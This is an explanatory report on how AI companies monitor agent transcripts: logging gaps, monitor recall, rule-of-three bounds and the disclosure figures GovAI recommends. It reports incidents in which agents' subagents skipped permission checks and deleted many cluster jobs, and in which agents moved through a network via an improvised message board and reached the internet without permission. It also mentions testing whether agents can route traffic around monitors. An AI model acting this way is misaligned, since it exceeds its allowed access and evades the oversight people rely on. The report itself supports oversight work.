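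Some activity leaves no transcript to search. In a case described in the commentary on the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People learned of it because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

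A log can also be empty because logging was turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month failure on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use disabled the filters that block help with biological weapons, and also stopped the system from recording which conversations the filters would have flagged. The lack of flags from those months is therefore not evidence that no misuse occurred.

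Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, which is reassuring if Sonnet 5 can recognize such misuse. Anthropic concluded that the episode made it more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about.

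The monitor reads long transcripts but misses more of the misbehavior in them. Suppose a log has 9 million short transcripts and 1 million long ones, and the monitor's recall is 87% on the short ones and 32% on the long ones, as in the MonitorBench tests. If a search finds nothing, the upper limit on the rate of misbehavior is about 0.4 per million in short transcripts and 9 per million in long ones. The tests that put text both before and after the misbehavior may exaggerate the problem for Anthropic, which runs its monitor many times within a transcript and so often reads an action soon after it happens. On Anthropic's internal test cases, the current monitor still caught 87% after 400,000 tokens of innocent activity.

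### What an outsider needs to know

METR also reported, in a security update (METR, 2026), that it had made an initial scan of its evaluations and had "no evidence of any agents hacking third parties". It promised a more detailed account, which outsiders would need to set an upper limit on the rate of such hacking, because that calculation requires the number of transcripts, the coverage and the recall.

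GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures about their offline monitoring:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real model might make, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

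Multiplying the first three figures gives the recall to use in the rule of three. The breakdown by type of deployment is essential because an average would have hidden the gap in OpenAI's coverage. Companies should also report how many attacks they planted, so that outsiders can calculate the margin of error.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reporting that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Staff read about 50 of them, which may be weak evidence about the rest.

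Reviewers can also see a real case and let it pass. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. GovAI's third figure would reveal this kind of failure only if the company plants cases that look as ambiguous as the real ones did.

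The longer misbehavior goes undetected, the more harm a model can do. A letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office complains that the earliest incident then known went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Before relying on a search of last month's logs that found nothing, a developer should know whether its searches usually find incidents within a month.

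Outsiders have so far had to take many of these figures on trust. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on the company's own report, so the reviewers could check the report's reasoning but not the transcripts behind it. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR has wider access for its investigation of the four incidents, including transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred.

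*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators inside a company could test whether agents can make their own traffic bypass the monitors. The evaluators could also plant their own cases without telling the monitoring staff when, which would measure the recall of the whole process, including the reviewers.
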